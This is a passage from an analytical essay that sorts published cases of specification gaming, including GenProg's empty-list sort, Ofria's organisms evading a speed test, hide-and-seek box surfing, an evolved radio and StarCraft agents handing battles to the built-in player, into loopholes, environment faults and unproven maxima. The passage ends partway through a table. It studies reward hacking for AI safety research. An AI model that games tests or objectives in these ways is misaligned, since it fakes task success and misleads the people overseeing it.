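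Programs that play NetHack, a dungeon game, also learned to repeat themselves. The aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. This may not have been the best way to score, because the game also gives points for descending. Like the submarine that never learned to surface for air, the programs may have lacked the ability to score higher.

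The pinball agent on the list moves the ball next to a high-scoring switch without using the flippers, then nudges the table so that the ball rolls back and forth over the switch indefinitely. Because the ball never drains, the agent's score will eventually exceed that of any ordinary game. Nudging is a normal part of pinball, but overdoing it triggers a "tilt", which the agent avoided. This is an ordinary loophole, much like the boat race, if the game's makers set the tilt limit where they wanted it, but an environment fault if they meant the limit to stop such play.

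In Tetris, a program called PlayFun paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Although the pause was extreme in length, it has not been shown to maximize the objective. Pausing is better than losing, but a player who kept clearing lines would presumably do better still.

The "indolent cannibals" come from Larry Yaeger's artificial-life simulation PolyWorld, where creatures needed energy to survive but used none to give birth. One species hardly moved. It mated, ate most of its children and kept some as mates. The simulation has no written objective to maximize, since creatures reproduce if they live long enough. The fault was in the environment, as with the Q\*bert cliff loop, because creatures could gain energy by producing children and eating them. This classification is doubtful, though, because Yaeger may have deliberately let creatures give birth without using energy.

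### Ships, pancakes and legs

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest between fleets of imaginary spaceships, two years in a row. Each entrant had a trillion credits to spend. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, Eurisko exploited loopholes in the rules, for example by buying a very large number of ships that could neither move nor defend themselves. Because the budget was fixed, credits saved on engines and armour could buy more ships. Omitted attributes end up at their minimum in the same way in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

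The fleets won the contest twice, which is good evidence that they outscored conventional ones. The case is still doubtful, because the details come from a single second-hand sentence about a program from the early 1980s and because it is unclear whose intentions the fleets violated. The organisers presumably wanted something more like a navy, but Lenat wanted to win. From his point of view, the fleets were more like AlphaGo's Move 37, an unexpected way to win, than like a flooded workshop.

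The pancake throw is an unproven maximum. A simulated robot with a pan, scored on the time before its pancake hit the ground, learned to throw the pancake as high as possible. A robot that keeps the pancake in the pan, or flips it and catches it, keeps it off the ground for the whole run. Under normal gravity, a pancake thrown ten metres up comes back to the pan in just under three seconds, and it would have to go up about 490 metres to stay in the air for 20. Unless the runs were very short, the intended behaviour would have scored higher. The robot probably threw the pancake because throwing is easier to learn than catching.

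The list also includes an agent that could modify its own body and grew extremely long legs, so that it could reach the goal by falling forward. The entry cites David Ha's *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design* (2018). One of the paper's agents had to cross hills, pits and obstacles. It developed longer, thinner legs, with a thick lower rear limb for stability and smaller front legs that helped it detect obstacles, and it learned the task in 30 per cent of the time the original design took. Longer legs were a real improvement for that agent, so leg length alone is not a sign of gaming. The falling agent is a better candidate because its legs were extremely long, but the entry doesn't give their length or indicate whether falling scored more than walking.

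### Tall creatures

It is also unclear whether Karl Sims's falling creatures scored higher than walking ones would have. He averaged each creature's speed over ten simulated seconds, and some creatures somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. Lehman and colleagues explain that falling was easier for evolution to discover than walking, but this does not show that falling was faster.

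A rough calculation suggests that falling could have scored higher than walking. When a rigid pole topples without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half its height. Over ten seconds, a pole of height h therefore averages h/20 metres per second, provided that it lands in time. That is 0.5 metres per second for a 10-metre pole, slower than a stroll, and 2 metres per second for a 40-metre pole, faster than most people walk. The score keeps rising with height, so a search that could build large enough bodies would select a falling tower over a good walker. Sims's program limited the number of parts and their dimensions, so the creatures may never have reached that size, which makes them a doubtful example of an extreme maximum.

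Tall bodies also appeared under a different objective. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), creatures competed for control of a cube, and some evolved to be exceptionally tall and won by falling on the cube before their opponents could reach it. In Sims's speed experiments, though, letting the creatures settle first was the only fix needed, and they then evolved to shuffle, crawl and hop.

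The system containing the 20-metre lens easily outscored two families of designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary search had identified as likely to be optimal. There is no such comparison for the falling creatures. Lehman and colleagues mention no error in the scoring or the simulated optics, and nobody had thought to limit the lens's thickness. It is still not known whether an even thicker lens would have scored higher, so "the end of its range" here means far beyond any sensible size, not a measured limit.

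Peter Krčah's jumping creatures are the strongest of the twelve entries, and the only one in which an extreme reappeared after a repair. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) presented a method for evolving a robot's body and controller together. Krčah wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, and occasionally a tall tower that stood still but scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

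Krčah then changed the rule to measure the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, since its lowest block never left the ground. Evolution then produced a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top, like a head. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and its foot swung up into the air. Some of these creatures scored nearly ten times as much as the jumpers, which would be about 70 centimetres if the comparison is with the 7-centimetre jumps.

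The scoring measured what Krčah had asked for, and the creature needed no bug in the physics to score far higher than real jumping would. Its body length was free to vary. A pole that flips over can lift its foot by roughly its own length, so a longer pole scores higher, up to whatever limit the simulator sets.

This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that the problem survives repairs, because after Krčah closed one loophole, the same variable reached an extreme another way. But this is only one repair, and a better one was available. If the rule had measured the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment, the flip would have gained little, since the head is near the ground when the foot is in the air. Sims scored jumping in much this way, and the cheat he ran into exploited a bug in the collision code rather than the height of a long pole.

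## Which cases are ordinary loopholes, or not shown to be maxima at all?

Fifteen more of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* look at first like simple loopholes or failures to learn. Seven are ordinary loopholes, though four of those are doubtful. In another seven, including the flipped Lego block, nothing shows that the odd behaviour scored higher than the intended one. The remaining entry, a robot gripper, is probably a fault in the environment. The table also includes the NetHack programs, which come from a later catalogue.

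| Case | What earned the score | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting repair | Output in sorted order | The program always returned an empty list | Ordinary loophole |
| Playing dumb | Passing a speed test, then multiplying | Organisms slowed down for the test | Ordinary loophole |
| Line follower | Staying on the track | The robot backed along a straight stretch | Ordinary loophole |
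| Roomba | Speed without bumper hits | It drove backwards | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
| CycleGAN | Rebuilding a photo from a map | It hid the photo's details in the map | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
| Block moving | Block at a target position | The arm moved the table | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
| Football | Goals | The player kicked the ball out of play first | Ordinary loophole, doubtful |
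| Lego | Lifting and stacking a block | The arm flipped the block | Unproven maximum, doubtful |
| Minitaur | Carrying a ball | The robot wedged the ball in a leg joint | Unproven maximum |
| Dying to teleport | Progress in Bubble Bobble | The player died to reach the restart point | Unproven maximum |
| Running gaits | Running | The model hopped and dived | Unproven maximum |
| Elevator Action | Game points | The agent killed one enemy repeatedly | Unproven maximum |
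| Road Runner | Game points | The agent died near the end of Level 1 | Unproven maximum |
| Go | Winning | The program passed forever | Unproven maximum |
| NetHack | Game points | Programs stayed on the early levels | Unproven maximum |
| Gripper | Handling a box in varied ways | The arm forced a disabled gripper open | Environment fault, doubtful |

### The flipped Lego block

The Lego case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), by Popov, Heess and colleagues. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Random movements almost never stack a brick, so the researchers also rewarded partial success. In the published version, the arm earns 0.125 per step when its fingers are around the brick, 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 when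 the bricks are stacked.

Popov and colleagues say briefly that the flip happened because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the block. Krakovna and colleagues add that the height of the block's bottom face counted toward the reward only while the arm was not touching the block. They name two missing conditions: the block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue block. The first condition alone would have ruled out the flip.

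The bottom face of an upside-down block is about one block's height above the table, as is the bottom face of a block stacked on another of the same size. So on Krakovna's account, flipping and stacking score about the same, and flipping is much easier. Under the published rewards, flipping scores less. At 0.25 per step, it could earn at most 37.5 points in 150 steps, while Popov and colleagues report that policies averaging over 100 points stack reliably. The rewards may have been different when the flip appeared. The researchers may also have measured from the bottom face by mistake, which would make the case a scoring fault. Flipping doesn't clearly beat stacking under any of these readings, so the flipped block is a poor example of an unforeseen maximum.

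### The Roomba and the empty list

The Roomba story comes from a tweet by a user called Custard Smingleigh, who connected a neural network to the robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting the bumper sensors. The network learned to drive the Roomba backwards because there were no bumpers on the back.

The sensors and the reward both worked as intended. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each second at full speed and loses 5 for each bumper hit. A clumsy robot that drives forwards and hits something every 20 seconds earns 45 points a minute. Driving backwards, it would earn 60, minus any time lost bumping into furniture. A robot that steered around the furniture would earn the full 60 in either direction. Driving backwards scores higher than clumsy forward driving, but no higher than the navigation the owner wanted. The tweet gives no scores, so the Roomba is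 a doubtful example of a loophole. No quantity goes to an extreme, except perhaps speed, which was supposed to be high.

The line-following robot is similar. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the track. It backed along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, and so avoided the curve ahead. A robot that followed the whole track perfectly would have earned the same reward.

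The sorting repair looks more like an extreme. GenProg uses evolution to fix bugs in programs, and its fitness function is the number of tests the repaired program passes. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order.

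The score did not reward shorter lists, although an empty list has the minimum possible length. A list with one number, or a sorted list of the wrong numbers, is also in order and would have passed the same tests as the correct answer. In the greenhouse example, by contrast, every extra litre of water raised the yield.

The tests lacked the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input. With that condition, the empty list would fail whenever there was something to sort. The empty list would have been a true extreme if the original tests had also deducted a point for each millisecond of running time, because every number left out would have saved time, making the empty list the single best output.

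If the only fault is a missing condition, a more careful programmer can add it, and the case does not support Yudkowsky's claim that strange solutions will survive better objectives. Lehman and colleagues say that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually stopped all of GenProg's tricks. Some programs, for example, slept forever to stay within a limit on processor use, although sleeping longer earned no extra credit. An ideal maximiser would also have no reason to prefer the empty list to a correct sort, since both pass every test and tie for the highest score. GenProg presumably found the empty list first because it was easier to reach. Because the empty list does reach the highest score, the case is an ordinary loophole rather than an unproven maximum.

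### Loopholes with better evidence

Charles Ofria's digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time, evolved ways around two versions of a test. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation he tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway. He had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

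Ofria then varied the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The organisms responded by performing the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs such a task with probability p. It passes the test with probability 1 − p and afterwards benefits a fraction p of the time, so its average benefit is proportional to

p(1 − p).

This is highest at p = ½, the middle of the range. The calculation is rough, but it shows that the best way around a test need not be extreme. Ofria then solved the problem by comparing each organism's speed with that of its ancestors throughout its life.

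The original test mistakenly repeated its inputs. The second test fixed this, but the organisms' rising speed shows that they still benefited from evading it. Like Krčah's pole vaulters, they found a new trick after a repair, so a problem that survives one repair is not necessarily a case of edge instantiation.

CycleGAN is a pair of image generators that can learn to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Its score depends partly on how closely the rebuilt photograph matches the original, and partly on how real the map looks to a separate network, the discriminator. Dharna and colleagues describe how CycleGAN learned to hide details of the photograph in the map as a faint pattern. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the rebuilt photograph, although the map showed only plain grey there.

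An ordinary map does not record such dots, so a translation without hidden details could not have restored them as accurately. This is good evidence that hiding the details outscored the intended behaviour. The hidden signal did not become extremely strong, because that would have spoiled the map. The classification is doubtful only because the discriminator is itself a trained model, so its failure to detect the pattern could count as a learned-proxy error.

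The remaining three cases depend on brief descriptions. A robot arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table moved the table instead, which is an environment fault if the makers meant the table to be fixed. Another arm hit a box and forced open a gripper that the researchers had deliberately disabled. This is probably an environment fault too, because the restriction was part of the set-up and it failed. In a simulated football exercise, a player facing only a goalkeeper kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper then had to throw it in, which gave the player a clear shot. This probably improved the chance of scoring, but *Specification Gaming Examples* gives no figures, and a coach might have welcomed the tactic.

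### Local optima

A behaviour can be easy to learn without scoring especially well. Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens that differed from those it had already seen. The agent stayed in the first town beside animated water and flowers, which kept producing new screens. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that these rewards were much easier to collect than the ones further on, but that does not show they were larger. Requiring a bigger difference between screens solved the problem.

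Learning programs usually improve in small steps, so they can get stuck at a local optimum even when a very different solution would score higher. For example, some of Popov's agents held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking it would have meant losing the reward for grasping before earning the reward for stacking.

Suppose such an agent has 100 steps left. If it holds on, it earns 0.25 × 100 = 25 points. If it releases the brick in exactly the right place and waits five steps for the stacking reward, it earns 95. If it releases the brick anywhere else, it earns nothing. Nearly every time the agent tries letting go, it will drop the brick, so it learns to hold on.

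Popov and colleagues also showed that the same reward could lead to better behaviour. When they rewarded only grasping and stacking, agents that always started with both bricks on the table slowly learned to grasp but not to stack. When the researchers began some attempts with the brick already in the gripper, some agents learned the whole task. This changed which parts of the task the agents practised but not the reward or its maximum, so a local optimum is no evidence of where an objective's maximum lies.

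### Atari, Go and NetHack

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared two learning programs, Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, on 61 games. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the agent in Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and kept killing the first enemy for a small reward. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a loop on a suboptimal policy. Rainbow averaged 85,499 points and Rainbow-IQN 77,010, compared with 4,387 for random play.

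The researchers took human records from the site Twin Galaxies, which had none for Elevator Action. It had records for the four other games in which they saw similar loops, and Rainbow-IQN scored far below the record in each.

| Game | Rainbow-IQN | Human record | Share of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 1,412 | 82,058 | 1.7% |
| Kangaroo | 9,567 | 1,424,600 | 0.7% |
| Krull | 9,410 | 104,100 | 9.0% |
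| Tutankham | 288 | 5,384 | 5.4% |

These figures suggest that the loop in Elevator Action is also far from the maximum, but the programs were not trained on the game's actual points. The researchers clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, a common technique, so a large prize counted for no more than a small one. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and averaged about 30 points out of a possible 300. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that under clipped rewards the best play is to knock the pins down one by one. A loop that earns few points could therefore still be a good way to collect clipped rewards. The researchers report only the points, so the loop in Elevator Action has not been shown to be a maximum on either measure.

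Clipping does not explain the Road Runner case. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether human oversight could prevent an agent from making even one serious mistake during training, which in this game meant any death on Level 1. A person blocked fatal moves for the first 4.5 hours, and then a network trained to imitate that person took over. Deaths fell from 5 to 0.1 per thousand frames but did not stop.

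*Specification Gaming Examples* says that the Road Runner agent killed itself at the end of Level 1 to avoid losing in Level 2. Saunders and colleagues give a slightly different reason. A well-timed death let the agent repeat part of Level 1, which earned more than playing a second level it had not mastered. They call this a local optimum and note that their agents never became good enough to learn to avoid dying. The human record is 2,038,100 points, so playing on can earn many more points.

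The Go entry describes a reimplementation of AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was allowed. It gives no scores, but under the rules of Go, passing cannot be the best policy for both players. If neither places a stone, White wins by the points usually given for moving second, so Black should play. Without those points the game is a draw, and either player could try to win by placing a stone.

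The list gives too little detail about three other cases to show that the odd behaviour scored higher than the intended behaviour. The Minitaur robot wedged its ball in a leg joint and wiggled across the floor, but a robot that walked with the ball on its back might have gone further. The simulated runner increased its reward by hopping and diving, but it might have earned more by running well. In Bubble Bobble, PlayFun used death as a quick way to travel, but it lost a life each time.

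The NetHack programs may have stayed on the early levels because they weren't skilled enough to score more further down. Dharna and colleagues say that the programs successfully optimised the score, but do not compare staying with competent play on deeper levels. Suppose killing weak monsters near the surface reliably earns 1,000 points, while a successful descent earns 5,000 and a failed one earns nothing. A program that survives one descent in ten averages 500 points by going down, so it does better to stay, while one that survives eight in ten averages 4,000 and does better to descend. The more skilled program would then behave more as the designers intended, even though the scoring is the same. An even more skilled one might find a stranger strategy, as the Q\*bert program did when it found the million-point bug.

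## If an agent exploits a glitch in a simulator or game, is the objective at fault?

In most such cases, the environment is at fault and the objective is sound. Another 22 of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, including the million-point bug in Q\*bert, describe programs that benefited when a simulator, a game or a piece of hardware did something unexpected. Fifteen of these are clear environment faults and seven are doubtful. Even the clear cases are open to some dispute, because researchers can often block the same exploit by changing either the environment or the objective.

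### How three of the glitches work

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks onto a cable that runs to two drums of tape, and every 10 metres the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. A simulator calculates how the aircraft slows down. The program receives penalties for stopping far from a target point, running past 335 metres, and putting too much force on the cable, the aircraft or the pilot. A perfect program has a total penalty of zero.

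According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect programs appeared suspiciously early. They braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the computer to store, and it rolled over to zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. The programs scored perfectly because a force of zero causes no strain.

Rolling over to zero can hardly be the whole mechanism, because an aircraft that isn't slowed would run past 335 metres and be penalised. Feldt's simulator ran in Java, where a decimal number that grows too large becomes infinity, and further arithmetic can turn infinity into a value called "not a number". Any test of whether that value exceeds a limit comes out false, so a program that produced it could escape every penalty.

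The second glitch comes from Nick Cheney's work on soft-bodied creatures made of cells. A physics simulator moves time forward in small jumps. Shorter jumps are more accurate but take longer to compute, so Cheney's simulator used longer ones for creatures with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells. In one long jump, a creature's lowest cell could pass from just above the floor to well below it before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected the error by pushing the cell upwards. Each push gave the creature energy that its body had not supplied, and it vibrated quickly across the ground.

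An invented example shows why the length of the simulator's time jumps matters. Suppose a cell falls at 1 metre per second onto a floor that pushes back like a spring, harder the deeper the cell sinks. If each jump lasts a thousandth of a second, the cell can sink at most 1 millimetre before the simulator applies the floor's push. If each jump lasts a fiftieth of a second, it can sink 20 millimetres. A spring's energy grows with the square of its compression, so the longer jump can release up to 400 times as much. With a real spring, pressing the cell in would take as much energy as the spring then released.

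The third set of glitches comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that the agents could move or lock in place. Hiders earned 1 point for each moment all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, while seekers received the opposite score. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before the search began.

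The researchers expected the contest to end there, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. Agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do this even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold it and push itself sideways, carrying the box along. A person can't do this, because pushing their body forwards with their feet would push the box backwards.

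The hiders found a glitch too. If they shoved a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, the simulator's contact forces pushed it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer reach it. The seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them into the air.

### The case for setting the glitches aside

In the aircraft case, an enormous braking force maximized the objective only because the simulator miscalculated the result. A correct simulator would have scored that force very badly, because it would break the limits for the cable, the aircraft and the pilot. The 80 programs in Feldt's published experiment do not appear to exploit this error. When he tested them on 10,000 landings each, the best failed 392 and the average program failed about 1,300.

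Cheney's team also got more realistic movement by increasing the damping at ground level, raising the minimum size of a creature and adjusting the length of the time jumps. Feldt put the responsibility on whoever builds the environment. He wrote that the environment must be free from errors because it judges every program and is therefore a "single point of failure".

These cases do resemble edge instantiation in one way, since the braking force and the number of cells both went to extremes. In another entry, a simulated runner called Half Cheetah, which earned reward for speed, went so fast that the numbers overflowed. Programmers usually check a simulator over the range they expect, so a search that pushes a quantity far outside that range is likely to find errors.

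Karl Sims's twitching swimmers show how an error can grow with the extreme. His simulator used Euler's method, which assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each jump in time. For a weight swinging on a spring, every jump multiplies the energy by

1 + (ωh)²,

where ω measures how fast the weight swings and h is the length of the jump. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per jump and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 jumps. If the weight swings twice as fast, the energy grows about fiftyfold. A creature that twitches faster can therefore collect far more free energy.

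This differs from the greenhouse example, where the extra water really does grow more tomatoes. Fast twitching would not propel a real swimmer this way, so a better method of calculation removes the incentive without changing the objective.

When William Punch's program put all its carbon atoms at the same point, the physicists patched their model to forbid this. The program then found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different law of physics, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Both failures came from errors in the model, since real carbon atoms have no such states. A correct model would have ended the problem, however many attempts it took to write one, even though the sequence resembles Yudkowsky's prediction that strange solutions will survive each repair.

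### The reply that the fault is a false assumption

Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself. The designers assume something false about the environment, and the agent exploits it. For example, the designer of a walking robot trusted the simulated physics, and the robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues accept that glitches can seem irrelevant to the real world, which has no simulator bugs, but they argue that the same failure can happen there. The designers of a traffic management system might assume that the software that routes the traffic has no bugs or security holes, and a clever enough system might find one. Designers can make such assumptions consciously, but more often the detail never occurs to them, and a complex task has more details to miss.

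A 1997 student competition at the University of Texas at Austin provides a small real example. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One program, a neural network trained by evolution, could name squares at enormous distances. It learned to win many games by immediately moving to a very distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Storing a board a million squares wide and a million high, at one byte per square, takes a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. The network was playing against other people's software, much like a traffic system that depends on routing software its designers did not write.

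The reply is convincing as a warning. Any system that acts in the world will encounter software, sensors and institutions that sometimes fail, and its designers will be wrong about some of them. But the reply gives less support to edge instantiation, because it describes a different mistake. Arbital's programmer goes wrong because she never thinks of the best-scoring option. Feldt could have thought of braking with enormous force and still dismissed it, because he would have expected it to score terribly. His mistake was about what the option would do. Edge instantiation is supposed to be a problem even for designers who understand their environment perfectly, and an exploited glitch cannot show that it is.

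### A radio with no simulator behind it

Glitches can also occur when a program works with real hardware, and Bird and Layzell describe an example in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. He used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches and left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. A computer built each candidate circuit on the board and measured its output.

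Transistors seldom oscillate by chance, so in early trials evolution had nothing to improve. Layzell therefore decided to reward the strength of the output even if it was only noise. His fitness function for frequencies above 60 cycles per second was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings are f_min and f_max, so f_min / f_max equals 1 when the frequency is steady. The last term is largest when f equals the target frequency. The readings took only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency.

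Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial. The signals fluctuated rapidly but were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

The physics here was real, so nobody could have repaired it. Layzell had in effect assumed that any steady signal would come from the circuit itself, but the evolved circuit's signal came from elsewhere. This supports Krakovna and colleagues' reply, as do other circuits from the same laboratory. One worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because it used the instrument as a path to earth. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

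The radio is still poor evidence for edge instantiation. Its signals measured 10 to 50 millivolts, while the successful oscillators reached at least 100 millivolts and came within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Because the fitness function rewards both signal strength and a steady frequency, they probably scored higher than the radio. The case counts as an environment fault because the circuits relied on an effect that Layzell had not allowed for. If stray radio waves are considered an ordinary part of a laboratory, the case is instead an unproven maximum.

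Bird and Layzell welcomed the radio because they were interested in how evolution produces new senses. They argue that a simulation could hardly have produced this one, since its programmer would have had to specify in advance how radio waves affect a circuit. Adrian Thompson's "logic gate" circuit, another entry on the list, is also partly a success. Thompson evolved a circuit on a programmable chip to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because of some electromagnetic effect between them. It worked only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature. Lehman and colleagues list it among the valid solutions because it did what Thompson wanted.

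### When the repair decides the class

The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover also learned an even simpler way to win, which was to run out of the area where the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their units and was good enough to win the battles. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in early experiments without any reward for partial progress. The researchers saw reward rising and thought the agents were learning to fight.

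The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore file the case under exploits of the environment, but say they would have filed it under flawed objectives if the researchers had penalised the handover instead. They treat hide-and-seek similarly. In early versions the floor had no edge, so hiders picked up a wall to hide behind and ran away from the seekers for as long as the game lasted. The researchers enclosed the space and also added a penalty of 10 points for straying too far outside it. Dharna and colleagues say this case could easily have gone under either heading.

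A little notation shows why both kinds of repair work. Let R(x) be the reward for reaching a state x, and let P(x | s, b) be the probability that action b in state s leads to x. Suppose that x is a state the designers do not want, that b earns nothing unless it leads there, and that the intended behaviour earns G on average. The agent does better with the exploit whenever

P(x | s, b) × R(x) > G.

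The designers can reverse the inequality by lowering R(x), which changes the objective, or by lowering P(x | s, b), which changes the environment.

In a hypothetical version of the StarCraft case, x is a victory won by the built-in player. A victory is worth 1 point. The built-in player wins 90 per cent of its battles and the agents would win 60 per cent by themselves, so leaving the area earns 0.9 points on average and staying earns 0.6. If the researchers make the handover impossible, P falls to zero. If they reduce the reward for a victory by the built-in player to 0.5, leaving earns only 0.45. Either way, the agents do better to stay, so we can't tell from the choice of repair where the original fault lay. The same is true of the boat race, an ordinary loophole that its designers could have closed by removing the lagoon.

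Patching the boundary works at any level of skill, but the size of the reward cut needed depends on how often the agents win. If beginners win only 5 per cent of their battles, leaving for 0.45 points is still much better for them, and the researchers would have to cut the reward for a handed-over victory below about 0.056. A penalty also works only if the researchers can detect the exploit. Layzell's equipment measured the signal but not its source, so he could not simply have subtracted points for radio reception. Measuring for longer, however, would have exposed the unstable frequency.

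### Asking the programmer before the exploit

One possible test is whether the programmer would have called the relevant line of code a mistake before seeing the exploit. The answer doesn't depend on what anyone later decided to change. The table gives the likely answers for the 22 entries and for the StarCraft agents from the later catalogue.

| Case | What the program exploited | Would the programmer have called it a mistake? | Class |
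|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Forces too large to store | Yes | Environment fault |
| Ceiling | A bug that threw a creature out of bounds | Yes | Environment fault |
| Clapping | A collision error that launched creatures upwards | Yes | Environment fault |
| Floor collisions | Long jumps in simulated time | No, a deliberate shortcut | Environment fault |
| Twitching | Errors in an approximate calculation | No, a deliberate shortcut | Environment fault |
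| Self-intersection | Forces between overlapping legs | Unclear | Environment fault |
| Suffocation | Energy gained by suffocating | Yes | Environment fault |
| Half Cheetah | Speeds too large to store | Yes | Environment fault |
| Hide-and-seek | Surfable boxes, leaky walls and endless space | Depends on the exploit | Environment fault, doubtful |
| Carbon atoms | A model that let atoms coincide | No, a missing condition | Environment fault, doubtful |
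| Montezuma's Revenge, key | A key that reappeared | Unclear | Environment fault, doubtful |
| Montezuma's Revenge, room | A treasure room that should have closed | Yes | Environment fault |
| Ice hockey | An opponent who vanished | Yes | Environment fault |
| Q\*bert million | A round that did not end | Yes | Environment fault |
| Sonic | Walls the player could slip through | Yes | Environment fault |
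| Strategy game | Crashes that averted a defeat | Yes | Environment fault |
| Superweapons | Weapons with merged abilities | Yes | Environment fault, doubtful |
| Tic-tac-toe | Opponents that ran out of memory | No, a deliberate design | Environment fault, doubtful |
| Wall walking | A bug that let robots climb walls | Yes | Environment fault |
| Wall sensor | A sensor that stayed on without contact | Yes | Environment fault |
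| Logic gate | Effects between unconnected parts | No code involved | Environment fault, doubtful |
| Oscillator | Radio signals from nearby computers | No code involved | Environment fault, doubtful |
| StarCraft boundary | A handover to the built-in player | No, a deliberate fallback | Environment fault, doubtful |

The question works well for the 13 entries with a plain "yes". Nobody would have defended a wall that Sonic could slip through or a sensor that registered a block that wasn't touching it. One of the 13, the superweapons entry, is still doubtful because nothing in it shows that the computer-controlled ships in the game Elite Dangerous were optimising anything. They acquired weapons with merged abilities, apparently through a networking problem.

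The question works less well for approximations. Cheney's team chose long time jumps for small creatures to save computing time, and would presumably have defended that line of code. But if asked whether a creature should be able to gain energy by sinking into the floor, they would have said no. So it is better to ask about the environment's behaviour than about a line of code. By that test, the floor collisions and the twitching are clearly faults, and so is the carbon model, which was supposed to give correct energies and did not.

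Sometimes even the makers don't make clear whether a behavior is a glitch. Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of strategy, and OpenAI says the researchers had not known the environment supported some of those stages. Yet the paper also lists surfing among the "small inaccuracies" that the agents exploited. The reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge may be an intentional feature of the game. In the StarCraft case, the game's programmers presumably wanted the built-in player to take over idle units, while the researchers who wrote the training software did not.

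If these disputed environments did behave as intended, box surfing and the StarCraft handover would be ordinary loopholes at most, because neither pushes any quantity to its extreme. The same is true of the hiders who ran away. They travelled far, but they only had to stay out of sight, and extra distance earned no extra reward.

The tic-tac-toe player is the one case that might count as an extreme maximum. The opposing programs were entrants in the competition, not built by its organiser, so their crashes were arguably not the environment's fault. The winning move was also far more distant than any that ordinary play requires. An even more distant move would exhaust the memory of larger computers, so the chance of a win could keep rising with distance, much as extra helpers raise the chance of a full cauldron. The case is still doubtful, because Lehman and colleagues do not report whether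 the trick won more games than good play would have.

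## What do reversed rewards, leaky data and faulty scoring code show?

These cases show how badly training can go wrong when a program miscalculates the score, but they are weak evidence about what behavior would maximize a correctly calculated score. Five more of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples* are scoring faults, though two of them are doubtful. The table also includes two faulty success detectors from the 2026 catalogue, one in Minecraft and one in NetHack.

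| Case | What the score was meant to reward | What earned the score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | Cheerful text | Text that people rated lowest | Scoring fault |
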